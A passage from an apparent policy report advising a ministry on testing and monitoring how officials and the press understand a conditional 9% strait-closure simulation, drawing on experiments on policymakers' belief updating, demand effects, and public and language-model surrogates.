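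Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference. More than half were negotiators, and eight led their delegations. Each first estimated the probability that warming by 2100 would fall in each of four ranges, given countries' current pledges. The interviewers then showed them one emissions path and the warming that 30 climate models projected for it, and asked for new probabilities assuming emissions followed that path.

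Anyone without private knowledge of the models should have adopted their projections, but only 19% gave answers that matched them almost exactly. On average, the policymakers' new answers stayed closer to their own earlier answers than to the projections. Of the three chart formats, the one that showed every model as a dot brought answers closer to the projections in three of the four temperature ranges.

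Bosetti and colleagues can't rule out that some respondents ignored the instruction to take the emissions path as given. A negotiator who thought emissions would rise further might have reported the warming they expected under their own assumptions. This would also be a failure to keep the condition in mind, but it would have led respondents to rely too little on the projection rather than too much. Asking respondents how likely they thought the emissions path was would have helped to distinguish this from distrust of the models.

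The test was also small for comparing formats. With about 72 people per format and the standard deviation of 25 points used above, it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Only 18% of the policymakers gave first-round probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale the rest.

Vivalt and Coville tested 400 people connected with development programmes, 21% of them policymakers and the rest aid staff and researchers. Each person gave probabilities for a programme's effect on school enrolment, saw new results, and answered again. The researchers randomly made the results better or worse than the person had expected and varied the precision of the results.

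People changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. They also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise the results were, though that evidence was weaker. By the paper's estimate, someone with both biases who saw six typical studies would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for an unbiased person, and would be too sure of it. The policymakers did not differ significantly from the researchers in either bias.

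Their answers were also very noisy. A person's new estimate lay between the old one and the new evidence in only 55% of cases. In the rest, it moved away from the evidence or past it, even though trained interviewers sat with the respondents. The ministry should expect its own officials' answers to be at least as erratic, which is another reason not to rely on a small sample.

In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022), 191 of the 1,469 US federal officials invited stated the most they would pay for six hypothetical programmes. Without help, they valued a programme with ten times the impact at only about twice as much. This rose to about four times as much when they saw two versions of a programme side by side, and to a little over three times when a calculator showed them the yearly cost per person helped.

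This is encouraging for the full framing, which also puts two cases side by side and does a calculation for the reader. But Toma and Bell measured how much officials valued a programme, and someone can value a programme correctly while misjudging how likely a strait is to close. They got useful results from 191 officials partly because each one assessed several programmes, with and without help.

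Spohn and colleagues found that officials can give more weight to the size of a result than to the quality of the evidence for it. The local officials in their study were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Whether the evidence came from a randomised experiment or a focus group made a difference of about two points, which could have been chance. Officials also rated the same kind of study as more trustworthy when its effect was large. Readers of the ministry's simulation may similarly give the 9% far more weight than the words "according to one simulated case".

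The same local officials were also over ten points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change rather than a change in percentage points. A rise in unemployment from 5% to 9% can be described as four percentage points or as 80%, so every version in the ministry's test should express it the same way.

Officials sometimes consider the quality of research. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors and other officials changed their beliefs after learning research findings and valued larger studies more (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2019).

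### People who guess the aim

Readers who guess that the ministry hopes for lower estimates may give lower ones. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured this risk by deliberately hinting at the answers they wanted in 11 standard tasks. They concluded that such guessing could typically shift results by about 0.13 standard deviations. That is a small effect, but in the ministry's test it would be about three points, more than half of the 5-point difference the ministry is looking for.

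The actual shift is probably smaller, because most researchers don't give participants hints. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, ran five experimental designs with more than 12,000 people and found that telling participants the study's aim did not change the results. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude in their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

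In Jung and colleagues' experiment on visitors to a central bank, the share who expected inflation in line with the bank's 2% target was 15 percentage points higher after a lecture on monetary policy than in the control groups. But visitors who have just heard the bank's staff explain the target have good reason to answer 2% when the same bank asks them about inflation, whether or not they believe it. Meeting people in person may make this problem worse, though Jung and colleagues worry about it more in online surveys and give this as a reason for experimenting in person.

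The simplest way for the ministry to keep participants' guesses about the test's aim from affecting their answers is to have a university or another department run it, and to ask about several risks so that the strait doesn't stand out. The ministry could also tell some randomly chosen participants in each group that the researchers expect low estimates. If their estimates are no lower than those of the rest of their group, guessing the aim is unlikely to explain the result.

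### The public and language models as stand-ins

Members of the public are much easier to recruit than officials, but evidence on whether they can stand in for officials is mixed. Toma and Bell repeated their experiment on 500 members of the American public, who were less sensitive to a programme's impact than the officials but gained about as much from the two aids. Vivalt and Coville found that online workers had much the same biases as their professional sample. But when Bosetti and colleagues repeated their experiment on business students who had prepared for a mock climate negotiation, the chart format that had helped policymakers made no significant difference. The students had stayed closer to the models' projections to begin with.

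A sensible compromise is to test five or six versions of the framing on the public and then compare the best one with the unframed scenario among officials. A framing that doesn't change the beliefs of 400 members of the public probably won't change those of many officials, although the result with the students shows that it might. Testing officials is still necessary because they have knowledge and loyalties that the public lacks.

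A ministry could run the test even more cheaply with language models, having a thousand simulated officials read each version overnight. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) replaced the participants in a behavioural experiment with model answers and ran the same analysis. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. The ministry needs to know how the versions differ in their effect on belief, and believable answers are not evidence that a model can estimate that difference, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states.

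A capable model will probably multiply the probabilities correctly, so it may never drop the condition, in which case every framing will look equally good. If it were told to play a hurried official, its answers would mostly reflect its assumptions about how hurried officials behave. Models are useful for finding ambiguous questions before the test starts, but the ministry shouldn't choose a framing from their answers until those answers have correctly predicted the results of several tests on people.

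A model can properly replace a human briefer if officials actually use that model to write summaries. In that case, the ministry should have it summarise each version and give the summaries to human readers.

### After release

Once the simulation is public, the ministry can check how people repeat it by collecting the first 50 or so briefings, speeches and news reports that quote the 9%. Two people should independently record whether the condition appears in the same sentence, elsewhere in the text, or nowhere. They should look only for the condition, not for the word "forecast". They should count headlines separately because many people read nothing else.

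Suppose 35 of the 50 documents keep the condition in the same sentence. That is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81% if the documents are a fair sample. The count doesn't measure what readers believed, and it gives a small newsletter the same weight as a national broadcaster, but it does show where the condition is dropped. If the ministry's own briefings keep it and newspapers drop it, the press release is the place to start.

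Akarsu and colleagues advise central banks to monitor a few simple indicators and repeat their message when its effect wears off. Every couple of months, the ministry could ask a few dozen officials to estimate the overall chance, though a sample that small will reveal only large changes. It should also search the next budget for the 9%, which would catch the most serious mistake.

The rule for changing the framing should be in place before release, while nobody has a result to defend. The thresholds here are suggestions.

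| What the ministry finds | What it should change |
|---|---|
| Readers' stated overall chance exceeds the implied one by at least 5 points more than in the no-scenario group | Move the condition and the expected case closer to the number |
| Readers' estimate of a closure is at least 5 points higher than in the list group | Explain why the scenario is severe and repeat how often the strait has closed |
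| Estimates of a documented risk, or of what a closure would do, are at least 5 points lower than in the list group | Cut the general warnings |
| Readers keep the condition, but fewer than four in five documents do | Rewrite the one-line summary, the chart title and the briefing template |

The ministry should test a revised version against the current one before replacing it, because fixing one of these problems can cause another. A single bad headline does not justify a rewrite. But if a minister quotes the 9% as the outlook, the ministry should correct the statement the same day and consider the framing later.
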